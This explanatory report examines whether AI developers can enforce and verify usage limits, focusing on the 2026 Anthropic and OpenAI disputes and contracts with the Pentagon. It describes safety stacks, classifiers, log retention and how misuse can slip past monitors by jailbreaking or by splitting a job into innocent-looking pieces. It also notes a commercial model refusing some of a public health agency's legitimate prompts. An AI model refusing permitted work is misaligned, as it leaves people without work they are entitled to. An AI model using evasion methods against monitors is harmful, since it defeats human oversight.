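# Can an AI developer enforce and verify limits on how customers use its models?

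## How a company that hosts its own model can limit what customers do with it

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often sell access to them rather than copies. Customers send text over a network to a model running in a data center and receive its answers. Each developer also has a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with its models, including some things the law allows. In 2026, two such entries, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous weapons, led to an open dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which many documents from that year call the Department of War).

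If a developer forbids the use of its model for surveillance and the customer is an army whose work is secret, the developer may have no way to know whether the army broke the rule.

Microsoft faced a similar problem in 2025, with cloud storage rather than a language model. On August 6 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store files of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) responded that its standard terms prohibit this and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*, the investigators examined Microsoft's own business data, not the customer's files, and found evidence supporting elements of the newspaper's reporting. In September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees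 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. By its own account, Microsoft was able to cut off these services, but it opened the review because of the newspaper's reporting.

### The Pentagon's agreements with AI developers

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, later described more than 400 pages of contract documents that it had sued to obtain. In them, the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", and to brief the military on what their models could do and what might go wrong with them.

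The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists as undisputed that US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners.

In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier might sabotage or subvert government systems. A California court ruled the designation unlawful in August. In a parallel case, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation on September 25, and Anthropic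 asked for a rehearing on October 13, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

Meanwhile the Pentagon found other suppliers for its classified networks. Its press release of May 1, 2026, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks that hold secret data (Impact Level 6) and the most sensitive classified networks, informally called Impact Level 7, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off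 Anthropic by October*).

### What happens to one request

Suppose an analyst asks a hosted model to match a phone number with a home address. On a developer's own commercial service, the request is subject to a series of safeguards called the safety stack. Anthropic has published the fullest description of one, so most of what follows relies on the company's account of its own safeguards.

The developer can first limit use by deciding who may have an account. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) mentions defenses against fraudulent sign-ups. Controlling accounts can block use, but only crudely. If the analyst works through a product that another business has built on Claude, Anthropic sees that business's account but not the analyst. The business can choose whether to send Anthropic a scrambled ID for each end user, and Anthropic notes that these IDs let it pinpoint violations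 more precisely.

Next a classifier, a separate program, scores the text for signs of a forbidden use. Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude and can run several at once, each to detect one kind of harm. The developer decides what a high score triggers. It can simply record the score, or it can give the model extra instructions to steer its answer, as Anthropic does with suspected spam and malware. It can also stop the model from answering, and only a classifier that can trigger this is called a blocking classifier. Anthropic reserves blocking for "a narrow set of cases".

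Anthropic's best-known blocking classifiers, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mainly guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A phone number with an address is far from what they are meant to detect. Anthropic's safeguards plan also allows some users to access models whose output these classifiers do not restrict, so a developer can vary blocking by customer.

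If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. Refusal is trained into the model, so it doesn't run as a separate service and stays with the model wherever it is deployed. It can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

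When the model does answer, the developer runs another classifier that scores the output and can block it. This check matters most when a user has tricked the model into helping, which is called jailbreaking, because a request that looks innocent may still produce an answer that is visibly harmful.

The controls described so far examine one request and its answer at a time. A hundred thousand address lookups look like surveillance even if each one looks harmless, but a company can see that pattern only if it keeps the requests. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers on its strongest models to be stored for 30 days. The requirement also covers business customers who previously had zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps nothing after processing a request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attackers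 send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works, and that espionage or extortion campaigns show up only across many requests. Storing requests doesn't block any of them, but it may deter customers who know about it.

Anthropic also reviews past traffic to detect misuse after the fact. It runs stronger classifiers on this traffic than it uses in real time, and for some risks it summarizes individual exchanges and then looks for problems across the whole account. By default, no Anthropic employee can read stored conversations. When the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

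The developer can then warn the customer or close the account. Closing the account blocks every later request, and the prospect of losing the model may deter misuse. How much it deters misuse must depend on what else the customer can buy. Michael told reporters in September that the "number one idea" was to get multiple models, and a customer with several suppliers loses less if one of them cuts it off.

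### What hosting adds

A customer who receives a copy of a model also gets its trained refusals, but most other safeguards depend on who runs the computers. A developer that hosts its own model can read logs, within any limits it has promised. It can retrain a classifier when it learns of a new way to evade it, and every customer gets the new version automatically. It can also replace the model or end access.

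OpenAI relies on these powers in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its account of its February 2026 deal for classified work. The document describes a cloud-only deployment with a safety stack that OpenAI runs, "including running and updating classifiers", and a right to terminate the contract if the government breaks it.

Customers resist log reading more than any other power the developer has, and developers have started to design monitoring that doesn't require it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which the customer's text stays either on infrastructure the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers under keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks look for patterns across requests. OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert but never the text, and can still decide to act on the alert. Anthropic's *Developing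 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) announced a similar plan after Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including large banks. Under that plan, the customer can also hold the logs and keys while Anthropic runs the detection.

The two designs differ in who receives the alerts. Under Anthropic's plan, they go directly to the customer, whose own staff handle them. That seems right for a bank worried about stolen passwords or a rogue employee. It helps much less when the institution itself is breaking the rules, because the alerts then go to people who already know. Under OpenAI's design, the developer would at least learn that something had happened, but would have no text to judge it by.

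### Four places to run a model

A developer has less control over a model the further it moves from the developer's own servers. In the table, the row on a partner's cloud is based on Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, as of autumn 2026, for Bedrock, its service for renting models from many developers. The classified row gives both what the California court recorded about Claude Gov and what OpenAI states about its own deployment.

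| Where the model runs | Who can see requests | Who can block them | Who can install updates | Who can shut the model off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer, within its retention rules | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| A partner's commercial cloud (Bedrock) | AWS, for models that require retention or review; not the developer | AWS | AWS, with models that the developer delivers | AWS; the developer only by way of AWS |
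| A government classified cloud | Claude Gov: the Pentagon's side, not Anthropic. OpenAI: has cleared staff "in the loop", with unpublished access | Claude Gov: not Anthropic. OpenAI: says that it runs its own safety stack | Claude Gov: the Pentagon's side, after testing a replacement model. OpenAI: says that it updates classifiers | Claude Gov: not Anthropic. OpenAI: claims a right to terminate the contract |
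| The customer's own machines or edge devices | The customer | The customer | The customer | The customer |

In every row the model may still refuse, because refusal is part of the model.

A developer that sells its model through Amazon Bedrock gives up direct monitoring of customers but keeps some control over access. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the model into accounts that its Bedrock team owns and operates. Developers cannot access those accounts, so they cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS can question a customer and suspend access if it finds a violation. The developer can still set conditions. Anthropic, for example, requires customers to agree to human review before they can use Claude Fable 5 or 5.1. AWS employees do the reviewing, and AWS's *Data retention* states that the content does not go to the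 developer. Anthropic also decides which customers may use its models on Bedrock with no data retention.

These arrangements can change within months. In June 2026, the same model had the opposite rule. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, and had no alternative setting. AWS's launch post described the same requirement. By the autumn, AWS had relabeled that setting as a legacy option that shares nothing. The cloud's name also doesn't reliably show who handles the data, because Anthropic sells a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, where it handles the retained data itself.

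Claude Gov is the only classified-cloud case with detailed public documentation. The court's findings rest largely on Anthropic's own declarations. The government did not rebut them, though it had a strong reason to, because its case against the company began from the fear that Anthropic could tamper with a model in use. Once Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. It also cannot patch the model like ordinary software. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

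OpenAI describes a different arrangement, and outsiders can check little of it. The February 27 contract amendment that The Intercept obtained has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The same document provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units. Even less is public about the other companies' agreements. In a July 6 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given no details of the eight classified agreements beyond the words "lawful operational use", and asked whether the terms were the same for all eight companies. The classified row may therefore cover several different arrangements.

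A developer loses the controls that hosting provides when its model runs on the customer's own machines. Microsoft said in its 2025 statement on Israel that it has no visibility into how customers use its software on their own servers or devices. OpenAI says that under its Pentagon agreement it will not put its models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone or a vehicle. But the Pentagon has other sources of models for those devices. On the day of the May announcement, Michael said that the new suppliers included open-source ones, which he called "a new effort here at the department". Anyone can run an open-source model on their own hardware, so a military that dislikes one company's hosted safeguards can look for a model without them.

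### Preventing, detecting and proving

People discussing these deals often conflate stopping a forbidden use, detecting it, and showing that it never happened. Each of these requires different evidence.

To prevent the analyst's lookup, a developer needs the model to refuse the request or a classifier to block it when it is made. The developer does not need to keep any data to do this. But the decision can rest only on what the request reveals, and classifiers sometimes block acceptable requests or allow prohibited ones.

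To detect misuse, someone outside the offending unit must be able to read records of use, or at least receive alerts generated from them. Detection can work even when it comes late and the records are incomplete. Microsoft's investigators found support for the press reports in the company's business data, without seeing any files. With Claude Gov, Anthropic had no technical means of preventing misuse beyond the model's own training, and no records it could read to detect it. The court called the Claude Gov usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

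Proving that a use did not happen is much harder. If the classifier never flags anything, it may be that nobody broke the rule. But the classifier may have missed a violation, or analysts may have split the job into pieces that each looked harmless, or done it on another company's model. The Pentagon could realistically do the last of these, because it deliberately buys from several developers and, as Vincent reports, uses different suppliers and deployment methods in different workspaces. To rule all of this out, a developer would need a complete record of the requests, some knowledge of what people did with the answers, and assurance that they did not do the work elsewhere. Hosting can provide only the record of requests.

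OpenAI makes a large claim when it writes that its setup will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". A red line is a use that the developer prohibits even where the law permits it. The only means OpenAI names in that sentence is running and updating classifiers, which can prevent some violations and detect others. Its security-cleared staff might also learn what the work is for, if they see enough of it, and the redacted oversight section may be relevant to that.

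Some engineers hope to replace part of the trust with technical guarantees. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali points to confidential computing, which seals off data while a machine processes it, and remote attestation, which lets a distant party check what software a machine is running. In principle, a developer could use attestation to confirm that its own classifier was running, unmodified, on a server it could not enter. Tetali lists software updates and whom to trust among the unsolved problems. Even perfect attestation would cover only the program that handled the request, so the developer could confirm that the classifier had scored the analyst's question about the phone number, but not what the army did with the address.

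## OpenAI's case for safeguards that the developer runs

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on Friday, February 27, 2026, a few hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Talks had started only that Wednesday, according to the blogger thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*. By Monday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling employees that the company should not have rushed the announcement, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop*. He had also gone back to the Pentagon to ask for changes.

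### What OpenAI announced

In its February 28 post, OpenAI named three red lines. It would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Anthropic has the same first two red lines.

OpenAI described how it would hold the Pentagon to the red lines. Besides keeping the model in the cloud, it would have "full discretion" over the safety stack and would not supply models without safety training. Its engineers with security clearances would help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". The contract would add legal protection. OpenAI said this setup would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines.

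OpenAI presented all this as an advance on its competitors. It wrote that some of them had weakened their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The California court later found that Claude Gov's monitor could score requests but not stop them, which supports part of that criticism. thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, had written that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests. The court's account seems more reliable because it rests on sworn declarations from Anthropic. Anthropic had little reason to understate its safeguards, except that the case depended on whether it could interfere with the model.

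### Why a filter might work better than a promise

Suppose a military agency buys phone location records from a data broker and asks a model which Americans attended a series of protests. If the contract forbids this, the ban has no effect until somebody outside the agency finds out, and on a classified network that may never happen. If the developer finds out, it can complain, sue or end the contract, but the agency already has its list. A classifier that works would block the request when it arrives, so the agency would never get the list, and the developer wouldn't have to prove a breach to a judge first.

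A filter is also easier to change than a contract. Nobody drafting a contract in February 2026 could have listed every way an army might use a language model over the next few years. OpenAI needs the Pentagon's consent to amend the contract, as it did in March for two sentences on surveillance. If OpenAI controls its safety stack as fully as it claims, it can retrain a classifier without that consent as soon as its staff notice a new kind of request.

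Contractual limits also depend on the customer's honesty. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that critics who distrusted the government's reading of laws and contracts could not also believe that Anthropic's contractual limits would have held. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* responds that Anthropic wanted explicit exclusions to leave less room for interpretation. That is a fair reply if the customer disputes the wording, but explicit exclusions don't stop a customer who secretly breaks the rule. A filter protects much better against that customer, provided it recognizes the request.

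The weak point is that OpenAI's right to run the filter comes from its contract with the Pentagon, the same customer the filter is meant to limit. OpenAI therefore still depends on a written promise, in this case that the Pentagon will let the safety stack stay in place. This promise is probably easier to police than a promise to avoid forbidden uses, because a company that operates its own classifiers should notice if someone turns them off but could easily miss a forbidden use.

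### Whether the contract fixes the law in place

The contract language that OpenAI published first allows use "for all lawful purposes", which the Pentagon had been demanding from its suppliers. It then bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon also may not use it for other high-stakes decisions if those rules require a human to approve them. Neither ban applies where no rule requires a human.

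The intelligence clause has a similar structure. It requires any handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and with a list of statutes, orders and directives. It bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but adds the phrase "as consistent with these authorities". It also bars use of the models for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act (which limits the use of the military as police) and other laws permit it.

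Almost every limit comes from existing law, so it matters what happens if the law changes. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would remain bound by them even after a change. Mulligan likewise said the company intended "lawful" to mean lawful at the time of signing.

*All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers on Astral Codex Ten, disputes OpenAI's reading. The writers are not lawyers, but they consulted an expert in national security law, who thought the reading highly unusual. They point out that the opening permission has no date, and they don't think the later clauses automatically override it. Mulligan's statement about intent doesn't settle the matter either, because she was speaking for OpenAI, and in a contract dispute an intention counts most when both parties shared it.

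The published text gives the following dates for the rules that it cites.

| Rule in the published text | Who can change it | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, on testing autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | January 25, 2023 |
| Pentagon policy on when weapons need human control | The Pentagon | None |
| Pentagon directives on foreign intelligence | The Pentagon | None |
| Executive Order 12333, on intelligence activities | The president | None |
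| National Security Act; Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Congress | Only the years in their titles, 1947 and 1978 |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Congress | None |

Only the first row looks like an attempt to fix a specific version. People normally cite the National Security Act and FISA with their years, and Congress has amended both many times, so OpenAI is very unlikely to mean the 1978 text of FISA. thezvi similarly sees a case that the contract fixes the version of Directive 3000.09, but not the versions of the intelligence rules.

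Even the dated reference gives limited protection. In the published sentence, the date is attached to a requirement that the Pentagon rigorously test AI in autonomous weapons. The sentence about human control cites undated "Department policy", which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress. The 2023 directive is also loosely worded. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Astral Codex Ten notes that the government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term that can vary from one weapon to another.

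Based on the published wording, the critics have the better argument. A sentence defining "lawful" by the law in force when the contract was signed would have answered them. The contract may contain such a sentence, but OpenAI has not published one.

### The March additions on surveillance

Tying the contract to the law as it stood at signing would not have helped much with the protest example, because that law already let agencies buy and analyze data about Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the same example in a television interview, saying that such analysis was legal but "never useful before the era of AI". Before AI, agencies did not have enough people to read that much data.

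OpenAI did not seem to fully understand this at first. When someone asked Mulligan on X whether the deal would let the Pentagon analyze commercially available data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) contrasts her answer with a declassified 2022 intelligence report on this practice, which the Pentagon had engaged in. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval.

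On March 2 OpenAI published two more sentences. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal data. Axios, which saw the wording, noted that the earlier text had covered only "private information", which left out location, browsing and financial data sold by brokers. Its sources said the parties had not yet signed the change.

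Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, tested the new wording by playing an "evil" Pentagon lawyer trying to get around it. Carson co-founded a political group that supports AI safety regulation and is partly funded by Anthropic, so he is not neutral, but his argument, which thezvi reproduces, can be checked against the text.

He starts with the word "surveillance". FISA, which the clause cites, defines it roughly as using a device to acquire the contents of communications to or from someone in the United States. An agency that runs purchased location records through a model hasn't intercepted any communications, so its lawyer could argue that this is data analysis and that the ban on surveillance doesn't cover it.

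Carson's imaginary lawyer would find "tracking" and "monitoring" harder to argue around, because he doesn't recall either having a special legal definition. He would argue that tracking means following a particular target over time and that monitoring also means continuing to watch, so a single search for everyone who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York would be neither. On that reading, the agency could run such searches all day, as long as each one stood alone. He would also argue that "the Department understands" is weaker than a plain statement that the clause prohibits these things.

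Carson still thinks the additions are an improvement if the Pentagon applies them in good faith. Existing law puts no comparable limit on using commercial data for intelligence, and he welcomes the new limit because language models will make such analysis far more powerful.

His hostile reading of "surveillance" also has a problem that he doesn't discuss. The second sentence expressly covers surveillance through "commercially acquired" data. If analyzing purchased data could never be surveillance, tracking or monitoring, those words would have almost no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. The narrower argument, about one-off searches, seems harder to rebut.

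The AI researcher Jeremy Howard passed on an informal opinion from the head of his law firm, who said that the word "intentionally" would leave out reckless or negligent surveillance and that the "applicable laws" could still change. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that an agency could sweep up Americans' data and then say it hadn't meant to. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock called the additions a significant improvement with respect to surveillance, but said that they did nothing about autonomous weapons and that nobody could be sure of their effect without seeing the full contract.

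OpenAI could train a classifier in its safety stack to block searches for the people who visited a mosque, if the contract lets the company block a use that the Pentagon considers lawful. Unlike a limit that relies on the contract's wording, the classifier could block a search without OpenAI first having to settle whether that one search amounts to "tracking".

OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services without a new agreement, but that promise is not in either of the two contract sentences the company quoted. Mulligan had earlier described the exclusion differently. According to Fortune (2026), she told an OpenAI researcher that the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most covert action and secret intelligence gathering.

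These are different boundaries. A Title 50 exclusion would still let the DIA use the model for some of its work, because only part of that work falls under Title 50. Excluding whole agencies would bar the DIA entirely, but might not affect intelligence officers on the staff of a combat command. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract excluded whole agencies, because that would keep the model out of urgent analysis for the war with Iran.

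OpenAI has since repeated that its limits are binding. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 2026) calls the three red lines "contractual restrictions" and says that the company's new principles apply to its Pentagon work. A spokesman told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects them. Neither statement reproduces the March sentences or the exclusion of the NSA, and the amendment The Intercept obtained dates from February 27, before the additions.

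### Whether a model in the cloud can direct a weapon

OpenAI was most confident about fully autonomous weapons. It argued that they would need edge deployment, with the model running on the weapon itself. Its contract covers only cloud deployment, so the Pentagon could not use its models for them.

Astral Codex Ten and The Decoder both object that a weapon can take instructions over a communications link. US crews have flown armed drones by satellite from bases thousands of miles away for more than two decades. A model in a data center could in principle do the same, with no OpenAI software on board the drone and no human making the decisions.

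How well this would work depends partly on delay. The drone has to send an image, the model has to process it, and the command has to travel back. Suppose this takes four seconds. A truck moving at 50 kilometers an hour covers about 55 meters in that time, so the model would be a poor choice for guiding a missile onto it, and useless for shooting down an incoming rocket. But a building doesn't move, so a drone circling overhead can wait four seconds for a decision on whether to attack it.

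Engineers could also have the cloud model pick the truck and a simple tracking program on the drone follow it for the last few seconds. Such programs are far smaller than a language model and need not come from OpenAI. The company could then truthfully say that it had put nothing on an edge device, although its model had chosen what to hit.

Jamming is a more serious obstacle. An enemy who blocks the radio link cuts the drone off from the model, and a military preparing to fight a well-equipped opponent would not want weapons that stop working when jammed. This gives OpenAI's argument some support, because a cloud model is least dependable in the wars where a commander most wants full autonomy. The argument is much weaker when the opponent has no jammers.

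If the connection drops, the drone does whatever the military has programmed it to do. It might fly home, circle until the link returns, or carry out the last order it received. If that order was to attack, a model in the cloud has made the decision, and neither OpenAI nor a human operator can call the drone back.

According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud restriction made little difference because any use of such models for weapons would run in the cloud anyway. That is plausible for the largest models, which need far more computing hardware than a drone can carry. If Anthropic was right, OpenAI gave up a use that was not yet practical.

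Cloud deployment lets OpenAI filter every request, which is a real advantage over putting a copy of the model on the drone. But the model's location only makes filtering possible, and the filter would still have to stop the weapon.

A model may also contribute to a strike long before any aircraft takes off. The Intercept, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that US Central Command used Claude during the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". An officer can ask a hosted model to rank a hundred sites using intelligence reports, and delay and jamming near the target hardly matter for that work. The published contract language doesn't clearly forbid this if the officer approves the list, even after spending only a few seconds on each site.

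In principles published in July, OpenAI confirmed that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of the process need closer scrutiny. The company will not support systems that choose and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits set by humans. It says humans need not decide on each action if they have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration.

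The July wording is looser than OpenAI's February red line, which was that nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It might allow a weapon that selects its own targets within an area and time window approved by a commander. OpenAI describes the February restrictions as consistent with the new principles. That is true only if "autonomous weapons" in February meant weapons without appropriate human control, and critics had already objected to the word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive.

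### What OpenAI and the Pentagon have not published

OpenAI's case depends above all on its control of the safety stack, but it has not published the contract clause that grants that control. Astral Codex Ten described technical safeguards able to block some lawful uses as the only part of the plan that might work, and found it odd that OpenAI had not shown the language guaranteeing them. It asked who decides whether a use is lawful, and what happens if the Pentagon thinks a safeguard makes the model worse at a lawful task. No public contract text yet answers either question. Altman reportedly told employees in early March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having full discretion over a filter.

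The Intercept's lawsuit led to the release of some of OpenAI's contract, but the government blacked out the "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section. This is at most weak evidence that OpenAI won something its competitors did not, because The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network contracts. The amendment's unredacted clause on embedded engineers gives them the job of helping government staff set up and use the system, but not of checking on the customer.

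However, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a released version of the earlier prototype contract under which OpenAI would supply "Mission Models" for national security with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had accepted an expanded version of the contract with the same number.

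OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesman said the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it when the company objected. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said the document was not the final version. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Neither party had released the correct version when The Intercept published its story in September. In the February 27 contract, the section with the same heading is entirely redacted.

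Even if OpenAI's account is right, the episode shows what the Pentagon wanted shortly before it agreed to a safety stack run by the company. If the model rarely refused requests, enforcement would depend almost entirely on the classifiers and the unpublished clause that protects them.

Some secrecy about defense contracts is normal. Bullock pointed out that Anthropic had not published its defense contract either, and that a contractor may not be free to do so. But Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept in March that OpenAI could clear up the confusion only by releasing the contract. Mulligan said she had no obligation to share the contract's language.

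OpenAI's description of its role has become more modest. In February it said it would verify compliance independently. In its July principles, it says that it "is not the right institution to oversee government use of AI", and that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in very sensitive settings. It gives the main oversight role to government officials, with audit logs and misuse classifiers as a supplement where the risk calls for them. The principles cover many partnerships, so they don't prove that OpenAI sees less of the Pentagon's use than it expected to, but they do make the February claim less credible.

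### Whether the classified system is running

OpenAI's models are probably in use on classified networks, at least in part, although the evidence comes mainly from one Pentagon official. In early March, thezvi wrote that the models were not yet ready for those networks. The War Department's May press release announced agreements "to deploy" eight companies' products, but doesn't establish that any were in use.

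On August 31 the Pentagon launched ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for everyday office work. This system is unclassified and separate from the classified tools for combat, which Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) describes as still in development and testing.

Ten days later, however, Emil Michael told reporters that all the work on Maven, Palantir's military targeting and data system, had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago", as Vincent reported. He added that Maven's users had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them better than Anthropic's product. Claude had been running on classified networks as part of Maven, according to Breaking Defense (2026), so Michael's remark suggests that OpenAI's models now do some of the same work. He had an interest in making the change sound like a success, because the Pentagon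 was still fighting Anthropic in court.

His remarks do not make clear how those users get access to ChatGPT. They may use the cloud deployment OpenAI described in February, where OpenAI's own classifiers check each request. Or they may use ChatGPT through Palantir's software on another company's classified cloud, where OpenAI's access could be as limited as a developer's is on Amazon Bedrock.

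## Anthropic's case for written prohibitions

Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to explicitly prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, even where the law allows them. Anthropic could not read or block requests to Claude Gov, so its limits depended on the model's own refusals and on what the customer had agreed to in writing.

### What Anthropic had already given up

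The usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. As of January 2026, it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That policy had always included the two bans. While they were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the July 2025 contract.

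Emil Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that he took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025 and read through the AI companies' contracts. That fall, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The court found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

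### From December to the deadline

Amodei and Michael began negotiating by email on December 4 and exchanged draft contract language, but the talks went badly almost at once. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Michael had asked about a hypersonic missile attack on the United States that Claude could help stop, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. Michael later declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic says every draft it proposed allowed missile defense.

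Michael described the phone call as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. The court saw it as an offer to make exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, Michael had a practical point, because an officer with minutes to stop a missile can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Any exception for missile defense would have to be in the contract beforehand.

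In a long email on January 15, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing how the military ran its operations. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, which an exception for missile defense would depend on. On February 15 Amodei wrote again, worried that some of Anthropic's intent had "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language", as Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) shows.

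On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

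Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses. In an email to Michael, he wrote that the draft seemed to remove Anthropic's red lines completely.

### "As appropriate" and the last disagreement

The Pentagon had offered its own promises but qualified some of them with the words "as appropriate". In one clause, which thezvi quotes and attributes to Michael, the Pentagon would "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system…as appropriate".

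A drone unit might remove the override because an enemy who stole the codes could use it to ground every drone. That might be sensible, and it would comply with the clause because the Pentagon decides what is appropriate, but nobody could then stop a drone that picked the wrong target. Anthropic's lawyers thought the phrase was a loophole, and judging by the quoted wording, they seem to have been right.

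On Friday morning Anthropic learned that Hegseth's team was ready to remove those words, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarizes reporting by The Atlantic and The New York Times. By the afternoon the main obstacle was bulk data on Americans. Michael wanted permission to collect and process commercial data, including people's locations and browsing histories. The Atlantic also listed their chatbot questions and credit card transactions.

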